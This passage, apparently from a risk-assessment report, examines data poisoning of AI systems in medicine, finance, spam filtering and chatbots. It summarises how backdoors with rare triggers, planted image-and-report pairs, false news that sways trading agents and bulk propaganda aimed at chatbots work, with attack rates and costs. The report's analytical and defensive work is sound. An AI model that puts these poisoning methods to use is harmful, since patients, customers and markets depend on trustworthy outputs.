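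Some of the other outputs would have faced more checks before reaching a patient. The researchers found that the model recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. A pharmacist checks for the first problem, and scanner staff ask about implants before every scan. The same poisoned model can pose very different risks in different tasks because several people handle a drug order, while advice to skip a vaccine may go straight to a patient.

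In 2018, Matthew Jagielski and colleagues poisoned regression models, which predict a number, including one that estimated patients' doses of the blood thinner warfarin. By poisoning up to 20 percent of the training data, they could drastically change many of the predicted doses. Too much warfarin can cause bleeding and too little can allow clots, so a wrong dose can injure a patient even if it looks plausible on a prescription. However, doctors monitor warfarin patients with regular blood tests, which give them a chance to correct the dose. The wrong doses were a demonstrated harm, while any bleeding was projected.

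In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted false claims into language models by directly changing the models' parameters. A false claim about a drug also affected the models' answers to related questions. An assessor testing a suspect model should therefore ask about a drug's uses, doses and side effects in several ways, since the fault may appear in the answer to a question the attacker never considered.

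### False papers and doctored image archives

Poisoned data can corrupt the output of medical software that consults stored knowledge, even without retraining. In 2024, researchers tested this on a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of links between drugs, diseases and other entities, which software extracts from published papers. They built a text generator that, given a drug and a disease, wrote a false abstract to make the drug look relevant to the disease. A second generator promoted a drug without targeting a particular disease.

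A false lead in the graph is several steps away from harming a patient. Someone looking for new uses of old drugs would have to follow it, and laboratory work or a clinical trial would probably expose it. There are fewer steps if other software treats the graph as a source of truth. For example, the output filter that Alber and colleagues propose checks a model's statements against a graph that software compiled from PubMed papers.

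A more direct attack targets the image archives that some medical AI assistants search. A doctor submits an X-ray, the software finds the most similar image on file, and a model reads the matching report before it answers. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, planted 40 image-and-report pairs, less than 1 percent of the archive in every test. They tested the attack on five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, using two collections of chest X-rays and three of tissue samples.

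The attacker did not know which images doctors would submit, but the search software rates chest X-rays as so similar that one image can closely match many others. The researchers altered the planted images almost imperceptibly to make them match more closely. They also kept the false reports plausible, because the models tended to correct obvious errors. The reports might describe an acute finding as chronic, replace one disease with another that has similar signs, or postpone a follow-up scan, and a busy doctor is also least likely to question errors like these.

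On average, the attack reduced performance by 8.78 percent compared with a clean archive. This figure is in percentage points, since the published scores fall by an average of about nine points from a clean average of about 58. The proportional loss is about 15 percent. Most of the scores are on a scale where guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100.

The average conceals a wide spread:

| Model and task | Clean archive | Poisoned archive, two search programs |
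|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, yes-or-no questions on one X-ray set | 93.9 | 92.0 and 93.5 |
| GPT-5, yes-or-no questions on the other X-ray set | 73.2 | 63.5 and 66.7 |
| GPT-4o, sorting tissue samples into two types | 70.2 | 39.6 and 39.0 |
| Gemini 2.5, the same sorting task | 3.1 | 21.9 and 0.0 |

GPT-4o's ordinary accuracy on the sorting task fell from about 85 to 70 percent after the poisoning. Gemini 2.5 was close to guessing even with a clean archive, and with one search program it did better after the poisoning, so some of these differences are noise.

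The attack's success depended largely on whether the search returned a planted pair. In the cases where it did, Yang, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o did no better than guessing on two of the three tissue sets. The main tests gave the model only one retrieved pair, so when that pair was planted, the model had no genuine report to compare it with. The attacker also needed a way to add files to the archive and a sample of its existing contents. In a hospital, such an attacker would probably be a staff member, a supplier or an outside institution that shares images.

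The attack does not alter the original X-ray, which the doctor still has. A radiologist who reads the image before consulting the assistant has a fair chance of noticing that the assistant has reported an urgent finding as routine. A general practitioner who relies on the written answer is much less likely to notice.

### Eight scenarios and their detection delays

To estimate how long such faults might last, assessors may turn to Abtahi and colleagues. They drew on 41 studies from 2019 to 2025 to construct eight attacks on healthcare systems, all at the training stage:

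| Target | How the poison gets in | Estimated delay before detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray model that looks for pneumonia | An insider adds images to the archive used for retraining | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Language model that advises on treatment | An insider submits false feedback | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | An insider submits false feedback | 3–6 months | Medium |
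| Tissue classifier shared by several hospitals | One hospital sends corrupted updates | Over a year | Medium |
| Any model trained on patient records | 200 to 500 fake patients recite scripted histories | Over a year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | An insider alters old allocation records | 3–5 years | Low |
| Triage in a crisis | An insider alters records of earlier crises | Over a year | Low |
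| Commercial model used by 50 to 200 institutions | An attacker poisons the supplier's training data | Over a year | Medium |

The paper describes its eight scenarios as "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents", and its detection delays come from expert judgement. None of the scenarios gets a high confidence rating, which would require direct support from experiments relevant to healthcare. The delays are also inconsistent. In one passage, backdoored systems run undetected for 6 to 24 months, but in the conclusion, detection often takes 12 to 24 months or more. These figures are reasonable starting points for a range, but an assessor should not treat them as measurements.

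One way to check these estimates is to consider how many patients are affected. Suppose 5 percent of patients normally die within a year of an operation, and a poisoned model raises that to 7 percent. The rise becomes hard to dismiss as chance after about 475 patients. A centre with 150 operations a year would need more than three years to reach that number, while a network with 10,000 a year would need less than three weeks. Both would then have to wait another year to learn the last outcomes. This supports the long estimate for organ transplants, which are few and have outcomes that take a long time to appear. It also suggests that a fault in a busy X-ray department could be found much sooner than Abtahi and colleagues expect, provided somebody compares the results.

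A long delay before detection is also less plausible when injuries are frequent. At the clinic's rate of 0.144 serious injuries a day, a delay of 6 to 12 months would mean between 26 and 53 injuries, and staff at a single clinic would probably notice a cluster that large. An assessor who assumes a one-year delay should therefore also assume that the errors are rare, scattered over many sites, or similar to problems that staff already expect. Abtahi and colleagues make the last assumption in their X-ray scenario, where the missed cases resemble known disparities between groups of patients.

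Abtahi and colleagues also argue that privacy law lengthens the delays, because detecting a pattern means comparing many patients' records. The scenario with fake patients depends most on this added delay. It needs no break-in, costs between $20,000 and $200,000 by their estimate, and creates fake records that the law protects as if they were genuine. But they concede that both US and EU law permit such analysis under certain conditions, and they describe the difficulties as operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers. A hospital can reduce this part of the delay by arranging permission for security monitoring in advance.

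### Would 100 to 500 images be enough?

All eight scenarios depend on the technical claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a model, however large its training set is. Abtahi and colleagues apply this claim to medical imaging as well as to language. They write that it takes about 200 to 400 poisoned images to compromise an image classifier, whether it trains on 10,000 images or a million. If that is right, a radiology technician could poison a national data set.

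Souly and colleagues provide good support for the claim in language models, for the behaviours they tested. The support for images is much weaker. Abtahi and colleagues cite BadNets for the comparison between 10,000 and a million images, but BadNets used handwritten digits and traffic signs and made no such comparison. They cite a 2018 paper for vision transformers, a newer kind of image model that first appeared two years after that paper. Elsewhere they support the claim about medical images with a 2022 study on a different subject, whether AI can recognise a patient's race from a scan. They list further references in a supplement, some of which may be stronger.

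They also propose repetition as a mechanism. A model usually goes through its training data several times, so 250 poisoned images amount to 750 to 1,250 exposures over three to five passes, regardless of how much clean data there is. Repetition explains how a model can learn a rare pattern, but the clean images are repeated just as often, so it gives the poisoned images no advantage where the clean ones train the model to do the opposite.

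Whether a few hundred poisoned images are enough to corrupt a model depends on the trigger. Suppose a set of a million chest X-rays includes 5,000 correctly labelled pneumonia cases from women over 70, and an insider adds 250 more such cases labelled "healthy". If each added image carries a small mark that appears nowhere else, every marked image in the set is labelled "healthy", and the model can learn that rule because no example contradicts it. The mark works like a rare trigger phrase in text, so a few hundred images might well be enough.

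Without the mark, the patient's age and sex would have to act as the trigger. The 250 false labels would then compete with 5,000 true ones and make up less than 5 percent of the pneumonia cases in that group, so a model that learns from the balance of examples would barely change. Yet in the X-ray scenario, which has no mark, 250 to 300 poisoned images among a million cause a model to miss pneumonia in particular groups of patients. An attacker might do better by carefully altering the images rather than only changing the labels, but nobody has shown that a few hundred altered images would be enough among a million.

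The fixed count also has exceptions among language models. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a forum post about an attack on fine-tuning data, reports that 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. The share of poison, 40% in both cases, determined the result, as it seems to have done in Yang, Jin and colleagues' experiment.

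For a medical imaging model, an assessor can reasonably assume that a few hundred poisoned images are enough for a backdoor with a rare visual trigger. An attack on a whole group of patients depends instead on the share of that group's cases that are poisoned. The training data for a rare cancer with 300 examples is much easier to corrupt than the data for pneumonia with thousands, so the shared tissue classifier scenario is more plausible than the X-ray scenario.

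### Has poisoning injured a patient?

None of these studies reports a patient injury traced to data poisoning. Alber and colleagues and both teams led by Yang demonstrated harmful outputs in experiments, and Abtahi and colleagues projected injuries from scenarios. However, their 41 sources were mainly research on attacks, and they did not search hospital incident reports or court records for cases.

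An injury caused by data poisoning would be easy to miss. A hospital that investigates a missed pneumonia will look at the X-ray, the radiologist and perhaps the software's settings. To trace the error to poisoning, it would also need the version of the model that read the image, a copy of the training data or the retrieved report, and evidence that someone corrupted it on purpose. Many hospitals buy their models and have never seen the training data. The hospital would then record the incident as a software error or a misdiagnosis, so the lack of a traced injury is not a reason for an assessor to set the probability of harm at zero.

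## Tracing harm in finance, from one firm's losses to market disruption

Data poisoning in finance can harm individual customers, firms and whole markets. A poisoned model may make a wrong decision about one customer, such as refusing a loan. Enough wrong decisions may cost the firm money. If many firms buy or sell because of the same mistake, prices may move for everyone. Experiments have produced wrong decisions and simulated losses, and false news has briefly moved real markets, but none of the recorded cases below involved anyone corrupting a model's training data.

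### From a wrong decision to a falling market

A firm does not always bear the full cost of its wrong decisions. When a bank refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, the applicant suffers most of the harm and the bank loses only the profit on one loan. When the bank clears a payment from a stolen card, it usually has to refund the customer. For the firm to lose much money, the errors must also be large or numerous and get past other safeguards, such as a fraud investigator or a cap on trade size.

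A firm's loss rarely disturbs a market. When a bank refunds $1 million to fraud victims, it sells no shares, so the refund doesn't directly affect share prices. A wrong decision affects prices directly only if someone trades on it, in amounts that are large for that market and faster than other traders can take the opposite side. One fund that wrongly sells $1 million of a large company's shares will hardly affect the price, but if a thousand funds do so in the same minute, they sell $1 billion, which could move it. A loss can also spread to other firms without any trading error if it is so large that the firm cannot repay its lenders.

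### What counts as poisoning in a survey of financial AI

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, sort 17 types of attack into three phases of a financial system's life:

| Phase | Types of attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and updating | Data poisoning (3), model poisoning (3) | Someone changes old loan records so that a credit model approves bad borrowers |
| Deployment and inference | Altered inputs (4) | A company adjusts its accounts so that one filing passes an automated check |
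| Operation and monitoring | Prompt injection (4), deepfakes that defeat identity checks (3) | A document contains instructions that make an agent transfer money |

They use the word "poisoning" only for the first phase. This report calls the second phase evasion. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) describes an evasion attack that makes small changes to live market data to steer a trading program.

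Deployment-time poisoning falls mostly in the taxonomy's third phase, under prompt injection. That category is a poor fit for a false news story, because the story, like the clinic's altered guideline page, contains no instructions. A bank that used the taxonomy as a checklist could therefore overlook false news, which worked far better than planted instructions in one of the experiments below.

### Poisoned credit, laundering and forecasting models

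To poison a credit model, an attacker could change the recorded outcome of certain past loans from "defaulted" to "repaid", so that the model learns to approve similar applicants. The opposite change would make the model refuse people who would have repaid. Zeng and colleagues describe both effects but give no figures, so an assessor would class these harms as projected.

A bank discovers a bad loan when the borrower defaults, perhaps a year later, but its records never show that a refusal was a mistake, because the refused applicant gets no chance to repay. An assessor who looked only at the bank's losses would miss the harm to wrongly refused applicants.

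Banks get even less feedback on money laundering, because they seldom learn whether a transfer they cleared was criminal. An attacker could add records that make laundering look like normal business, or that make normal business look suspicious and overwhelm the bank's investigators with false alarms. Some detection systems use no labels and instead group similar accounts. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Villani and colleagues that disrupted this kind of grouping by altering 1 to 20 percent of the data. The experiment used images and text, and Zeng and colleagues inferred its relevance to bank accounts.

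Forecasting models have been tested more directly. Gallagher and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict stock prices and futures returns, then swapped the "buy" and "sell" labels on 10 percent of the training examples, chosen for their effect on profit. Zeng and colleagues report that the model's losses rose by more than 130 percent. A modest poison rate can therefore greatly increase losses, but the percentage alone is not enough to tell whether the loss was large relative to the portfolio. The labels in such a system come from price history, which an outsider cannot easily rewrite, so the more likely attackers are an employee or the company that supplies the data.

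An assessor should check how an attack works and not rely on its label, as a 2016 experiment shows. Alfeld and colleagues made limited changes to recorded natural-gas prices and produced false spikes and dips in a model's forecasts. Zeng and colleagues class this as a training attack, although the model stayed fixed and the attack changed only the past prices it used to calculate the forecasts. If those prices are in a stored file, this is deployment-time poisoning, and the forecasts recover as soon as someone restores the file.

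Lenders and payment firms often retrain their models on recent data, so an attacker can poison the data a little at a time. In a 2024 experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the model misclassified 0.21 percent of cases after five rounds of retraining, 0.73 percent after ten and 30 percent after fifteen. An alarm set at 1 percent would not have gone off during the first ten rounds. The data was artificial and had only two dimensions, so the same timing should not be expected in a credit model. But the experiment shows that low error rates in early rounds are weak evidence that later rounds will be safe.

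### A fraud detector that misses more fraud

The most useful figures for estimating a firm's loss come from Kure and colleagues (2025), who tested a model that detects insurance fraud. Zeng and colleagues report that flipping 5 percent of the training labels reduced the share of frauds the model caught from 88 to 47 percent.

This effect is surprisingly large for random changes. One likely reason is that fraud is rare. Suppose 60 of 1,000 training claims are fraudulent, and an attacker swaps the labels of 25 fraudulent claims with those of 25 genuine ones. That changes only 5 percent of the labels but mislabels 42 percent of the frauds. If half the claims were fraudulent, the same swap would mislabel only 5 percent of the frauds. As in the X-ray scenario, the relevant poison rate is the one within the affected group.

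Now suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 2 percent are fraudulent, and pays $5,000 on each fraudulent claim it misses. These inputs are invented, so the resulting loss is projected:

| | Model catches 88% | Model catches 47% |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught in a year | 1,760 | 940 |
| Frauds missed in a year | 240 | 1,060 |
| Cost of missed frauds | $1.2 million | $5.3 million |

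The poisoned model lets through 820 more frauds a year and costs the insurer another $4.1 million. If human investigators catch half of the extra frauds, the added cost falls to about $2 million. If criminals notice the weakness and submit twice as many false claims, the model misses 2,120 of them, and the added cost rises to $9.4 million without investigators.

The poisoning is unlikely to go unnoticed for a full year, though. The clean model catches about 67 frauds every two weeks, while the poisoned one catches about 36. That gap is nearly four times the usual random variation, so an insurer that tracks the number and confirms frauds promptly could notice the drop within two weeks, after losing roughly $160,000. An attacker who wanted to steal for longer would do better with a backdoor that clears only the attacker's own claims. The number of frauds caught would then hardly change, and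 the insurer would have to estimate the loss from the number and size of claims that one group could submit.

### False news and false records in simulated portfolios

A trading agent is a language model that reads prices and news to decide whether to buy, sell or hold. Researchers usually test these agents with backtests, which replay old prices and calculate what the agent's orders would have earned. A backtest involves no real money, and the agent's orders do not change the replayed prices, so it can show wrong decisions and simulated losses but not market disruption.

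*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gave each agent $5,000 to trade about 100 Nasdaq-100 stocks over one month of past prices, with no fees. One type of agent chose its own steps, and the other followed a fixed sequence. The table shows their returns.

| What the attacker changed | Agent that chose its own steps | Agent with fixed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +7.8% | About +1% |
| News | +5.3% | +5.8% |
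| Saved records of past trades | +1.9% | −0.2% |
| Holdings shown to the agent | +9.8% | −61.0% |

The first agent earned 11.6 percent with genuine news, so the false news reduced its return by more than six percentage points, though it still made a profit. The agent with fixed steps earned more with false news than in the clean runs. Yan and colleagues say its rigid procedure partly protected it, but they show no run in which this agent received genuine news, so the comparison can't establish that.

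One agent lost 61 percent because it kept selling shares it no longer owned. Whenever it checked its holdings, the attacker's software reported that it still had some. The rules allowed short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and loses money if the price rises, so the agent built up a huge bet against a rising market. The other agent was falsely told that it owned none of a particular stock, so it kept buying. The stock rose and the attack made the agent a profit, so a firm that watched only its returns would not have noticed anything wrong.

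The false trade records are deployment-time poisoning, while the false holdings are closer to evasion. The test lasted only one month, and monthly returns as volatile as those of the agent that read genuine news would typically vary by almost nine percentage points, so only the 61 percent loss is far outside what chance could produce.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes another simulated test, in which Rizvani and colleagues altered one day's headlines in ways a human reader would not see. The trading system combined a price forecast with a language model's reading of the news, and the researchers tried nine language models. In the worst result, the attack lowered annual returns by 17.7 percentage points, or $177,000 on a $1 million account.

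### When a changed decision costs money, and when it does not

In Wang and Saxena's own experiment, the attacker can only post on public channels. They built a simple trading agent on GPT-4o-mini and gave it prices and news for 15 US stocks with one false item added. They counted an attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares. False information succeeded in 62 percent of trials, while planted instructions succeeded in 14 percent. Two false reports of misconduct by company executives changed the decision on all 15 stocks every time. Without a false item, the agent repeated its original decision in all 150 runs, so chance does not explain these results.

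The 62 percent figure applies only when the false item has already reached the agent, so it leaves out the retrieval condition that Zou and colleagues described. It also varies by target, from 34 percent for Microsoft shares to 87 percent for Amazon shares. In a smaller test on five stocks, attacks succeeded 70 percent of the time when the agent was instructed to trade aggressively and 28 percent when it was instructed to be conservative.

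Larger models gave only partial protection. For five of the strongest attacks, the success rate fell from 65 percent with GPT-4o-mini to 44 percent with GPT-4o and 45 percent with GPT-5. The presentation of the false item could matter more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the item was labelled adversarial, but changed it in 46 percent of trials when the same item appeared as an ordinary headline. A supplier's test with labelled attacks could therefore make a vulnerable agent look safe.

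These wrong decisions did not reliably lose money. In a two-month backtest on six stocks, each agent had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. A single false item raised the final balance by an average of $30 if it was good news and $125 if it was bad news. Repeated false good news raised it by an average of $1,309 because prices happened to rise, though most of that average came from one stock. Repeated false bad news lowered it by an average of $309. The attacker chose the direction of the bet in each case, but whether it made money depended on how prices moved. The agent also took on risk its owner had not chosen. With false good news, the largest fall in the account's value grew by an average of 7.9 percentage points.

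In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) found a similar pattern in systems that forecast events. They used 183 questions about stocks and 308 from prediction markets, where people bet on matters such as elections and sports. When they gave a system one false article that contradicted its earlier forecast, the forecast reversed in 82 percent of stock cases and 74 percent of prediction-market cases. Rerunning the stock questions without the false article reversed 17 percent of forecasts.

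They also measured how often a system would find the article on its own. Most systems that searched once found it in 2 to 4 percent of runs, and the best of them in 15 percent. Two systems modelled on leading commercial forecasters, which run many searches, found it in about 90 percent. On stock questions, these two then reversed 33 and 41 percent of the forecasts that had contradicted the article. Those are the figures to use for a similar system, because the 82 percent applies only after the article has reached the model in a prominent position.

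The attack's effect barely showed in average accuracy. The forecasters predicted the direction of a stock correctly 48 percent of the time before the attack and 52 percent after it. But when the false article pointed the wrong way, accuracy fell from 50 to 15 percent, and when it pointed the right way, accuracy rose from 46 to 86 percent. The two effects cancelled out because the articles pointed the right way about half the time. An attacker with inside knowledge could choose the wrong direction on purpose, and the harm would not average out.

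An article's effect is also weaker on longer-term forecasts. In a separate test, one false article reversed 72 percent of opposing seven-day forecasts and 54 percent of opposing thirty-day forecasts. A firm that trades within days is therefore more exposed than one that invests for months.

### Two false reports that moved real prices

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within three minutes, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost an estimated $136 billion in value, or about 1 percent. Prices recovered within minutes once the AP and the White House denied the report.

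This recorded market disturbance shows that one false message can move a whole market if it comes from a source that traders trust. Some traders were computer programs that scanned the news, and for them the tweet worked much like a poisoned document. But nobody corrupted a training set, and the event predates the language models now used for trading. The lasting harm was also smaller than the $136 billion, since anyone who held their shares throughout ended the day with roughly what they had before. The losses fell on people who sold near the bottom.

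In May 2015, someone submitted a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon through the public filing system of the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The offer was for $18.75 a share, almost three times the market price. Avon's shares rose by as much as 20 percent before the company said it had received no such offer. The SEC brought fraud charges against a Bulgarian man the following month.

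The Avon case shows that an official channel can carry a false document. The filing system published a offer for the company from a firm that did not exist. One defence Wang and Saxena suggest is to let agents act only on claims with proof of origin, such as an SEC filing number, but the false offer had a filing number. Only Avon's shares moved, so the case does not show that a false filing can disturb a whole market.

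It also shows how much investors' doubts can limit the damage. If everyone had believed the offer, the price would have approached $18.75, a rise of about 180 percent. The actual rise of 20 percent suggests that investors as a group gave the offer about a one in nine chance. Many identical trading agents might have discounted the offer less.

### How a few hundred agents could cause a crash

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested how such a crowd might behave. They first asked three recent models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google what to do with 300 shares of a company after an unsourced report that it was under investigation. The DeepSeek and Google models sold every time, and OpenAI's sold 77 percent of the time. When they sold, the models sold all or nearly all of the shares.

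The researchers then built a simulated market in which hundreds of agents made these decisions. The market traded one stock, worth $100, for an hour. Ordinary investors bought whenever the price fell below $100, and each agent reconsidered its position once every four minutes. The false report alone lowered the price by 0.1 percent. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused a fall of at least 5 percent in 2 percent of runs. This share rose to 92 percent with 200 agents and 100 percent with 300.

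The agents had such a large effect because they sold everything at almost the same time. Four hundred agents held 120,000 shares between them, and when they sold after the false report, the price fell by 9.6 percent on average. It fell by only 2.6 percent when a single seller sold that many shares steadily over ten minutes, with no agents in the market. After the agents' sale, the price recovered within minutes, but their owners had lost about 5 percent of their holdings.

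These figures describe a stock that few people trade. In a market 100 times as deep, an attacker would need roughly 20,000 agents instead of 200, each with $30,000 in the same stock. According to Wang and Saxena, the broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026. The attacker would therefore need about 13 percent of those accounts in the deeper market, compared with about 0.1 percent in the smaller one. This makes a crash in a small company's shares seem much more plausible than one in a large company's.

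The researchers also showed the three models several old hoaxes. When the AP tweet appeared without the president's name, the DeepSeek and Google models sold at least 96 percent of the time. The OpenAI model almost always held its shares and usually said that the report needed confirmation. When the name was left in, Google's model sold only 28 percent of the time, and most of its other replies identified the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Testing a model with famous hoaxes can therefore make it look more cautious than it would be with a new hoax.

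All of this harm was demonstrated in a simulation. A crash in a real market is a projected harm, because it would depend on how many agents own the stock and how quickly other investors step in.

### The argument over systemic risk

Financial authorities worry most about many firms making the same mistake at once. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and make a market shock worse, and that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, highlighted the industry's dependence on a few AI suppliers. Official concern grew in 2026. As Wang and Saxena report, the Bank of England warned mid-year that autonomous agents could cause a market meltdown, and in June Democrats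 on a US House committee sent the SEC 13 questions about herding and related risks from AI trading agents.

Experiments support part of this concern. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, the same set of false headlines changed the decisions of four models from three companies in 46 to 72 percent of trials. Another study that Wang and Saxena cite found that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters has the same correlation *r*, this number equals 10 / (1 + 9*r*), so *r* is about 0.68. At that correlation, replacing one agent with ten would do little to average out a shared error.

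Speed makes herding worse because people have less time to check a report. In the simulated market, a large sale with no false news lowered the price by 9.2 percent. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by 17.3 percent, and by 35.9 percent when the agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes.

Trading halts can limit a price fall, but the existing US rule may be a poor match for this kind of selling. US exchanges pause trading in a stock when its price moves too far from its recent average. In the simulation, this pause did not start in any of the 300 runs with a false headline and 200 or 400 agents, because the price fell gradually over four minutes and the recent average fell with it. A stricter rule, which froze the agents' orders after the first sharp drop, reduced the average fall from 9.6 to 1.1 percent.

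Arbitrage should also limit a crash, because investors who see that a share is too cheap can buy it and profit when the price recovers. The simulated market includes such investors, and the price recovers quickly, but they always know that the share is worth $100. Real investors would not know at first whether the report was false, and some would wait, so a real price may not recover as easily. The simulation also makes the crash look too easy to cause, because its agents all own the same stock and use the same model.

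The diversity of traders' strategies is probably the best reason to doubt the more alarming forecasts. Professional funds hold different assets, trade over different periods and often keep their methods secret. Even among the three models in the simulation, one ignored the AP tweet while the other two sold. If half the agents in a market don't act on a false report, an attacker needs roughly twice as many agents to cause the same fall. This protection weakens if brokers steer most of their customers to the same few models, so an assessor should find out both how many agents are in a market and which models they use.

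Quick correction limits the harm from false news, as it did in 2013. It would help much less if many banks shared a poisoned credit model, because a public statement would not fix the model, and the first sign might be an unusual number of defaults a year later. But the losses could still be limited. Suppose 50 banks each lend $1 billion a year using the same poisoned model, which raises defaults from 2 to 4 percent in one-tenth of their loans. If the banks lose half the value of each defaulted loan, the attack costs them $50 million a year in total, or $1 million each. Few banks would fail from that. To threaten them, the attacker would have to corrupt a much larger share of lending decisions, which would make the attack easier to notice.

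## Recorded incidents and harm in other settings

Outside the laboratory, people have corrupted the feedback that trains a spam filter, the samples that antivirus firms share, a chatbot that learned from strangers, and web pages that chatbots cite. There is usually good evidence of the attempt but weak evidence of harm. An assessor can therefore use these cases to judge how likely an attempt is, but not to estimate reliably how much damage it would do.

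| Case | Stage | Corrupted material | Recorded effect | How it came to light | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus samples, 2013 | Training-time, in a broad sense | Files that security firms share | Antivirus software blocked harmless printer software | Customers complained | Disputed |
| Tay, 2016 | Learning in use, by an undisclosed mechanism | Users' messages | Offensive posts, then a shutdown | Anyone could read the posts | Microsoft blamed a coordinated group but named nobody |
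| Gmail, 2017–2018 | Training-time | Users' "not spam" reports | None published | Google's monitoring | Spammers, unnamed |
| Ransomware samples, 2020 | Training-time | Files on a sharing service | Security products labelled broken files as ransomware | An unusual rise in reports | Unknown |
| Pravda network, audits from 2025 | Deployment-time; training-time unproven | Web pages and Wikipedia links | Chatbots cited the network | Researchers' audits | Good for the pro-Russian source, weaker for an intent to target AI |
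| "Project 2026" | Planned for search engines and chatbots | Imitation reference sites | None shown | Leaked documents | Good for the plan |

### Systems that learn from strangers

Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to learn the conversational style of 18- to 24-year-olds. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), describes how users fed it racist and inflammatory messages. Within 16 hours Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them denying the Holocaust. Microsoft shut it down and apologised.

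Microsoft's Tay chatbot caused recorded harm, but it is uncertain whether that harm arose in training or in deployment, because Microsoft never disclosed the technical weakness. Some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. The incident is good evidence that strangers will abuse an open system within hours, but it doesn't help estimate how many bad messages would corrupt a model.

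The antivirus case did more practical damage. Security firms share suspicious files and automatically derive detection rules from them. In March 2013, Microsoft's customers complained that its antivirus program had quarantined harmless printer software. Microsoft found that someone had added malicious code to a copy of the printer file and circulated it, which led automated systems to treat the harmless original as malicious too. Its researchers eventually found thousands of similarly altered files. In 2015, Reuters reported that two former employees of a rival firm had accused the firm of such sabotage, which it denied. Some of the detection rules may have been simple matches rather than learned models, so this is training-time poisoning only in a broad sense.

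Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or legitimate. Elie Bursztein of Google reported at least four large attempts to skew the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers marked huge amounts of spam as legitimate. He gave no figure for how much extra spam got through.

In a related 2020 case from MITRE's catalogue, someone uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files. Most would not run, but security products began to label them as that ransomware. McAfee researchers noticed the unusual rise in reports. A wrong label on a broken file does no direct harm, but a model trained on such files could learn the wrong features.

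All these systems took in material from people the operator did not know, and updated quickly. An assessor should assume that somebody will try to poison a system like that. The same cases give much less reason to expect frequent attempts on a model that a hospital trains once on its own files.

### The Pravda network in chatbots' answers

The Pravda network's websites republish pro-Russian material in bulk. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, that the network puts out more than 3.6 million articles in a year. The sites seem to have few readers. The Decoder reported that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

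Researchers therefore suspected that the material was intended for software. They coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing text in bulk so that language models will absorb or retrieve it. They were cautious about the motive, writing only of "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

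The most quoted measurement comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In early 2025 it tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, using three kinds of prompt: a neutral question, a question that assumed the story was true, and a request from someone who wanted to spread it. According to Gizmodo's *Russia Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*, the chatbots repeated the false story 33.55 percent of the time, debunked it 48.22 percent of the time, and gave no answer the rest of the time.

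A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure in April 2025. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports a third measurement, by the German broadcaster NDR.

| Test | Questions | Answers supporting a false claim | Citations of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 stories, three phrasings, ten chatbots | 33.55% | By seven of the ten chatbots |
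| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 prompts, four chatbots, 416 answers | 5% | In 8% of answers |
| NDR | 30 queries | Not reported | In 2 of the 30 |

The two larger tests used different kinds of prompts. A third of NewsGuard's were written as if by a propagandist. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* also criticises the company for not publishing its full prompts or coding rules, and for including in its count some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. Lawfare reports that NewsGuard got a nearly identical result, 31.75 percent, for a different Russian operation in July 2024. NewsGuard's one-third result for Pravda may therefore reflect how chatbots handle loaded questions more than anything particular to Pravda's large volume of articles.

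The lower figure is also biased, because three of the 13 prompts concerned famous claims that the press had already debunked, and no answer to those cited the network. All 34 citations came from the ten narrower prompts, where the rate was about 11 percent. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, only four used a Pravda link to do so. At least 17 must therefore have had some other basis, such as another website, the model's training or invention.

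The study attributes most of the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and contrasts this with deliberate manipulation. But both explanations can be true, because an attacker who knows that nobody has written about a subject can fill the gap, leaving the search with nothing better to return. The attacker then meets the retrieval condition from Zou and colleagues' experiments with very little effort. An assessor therefore needs to know which of the system's subjects have few reliable pages.

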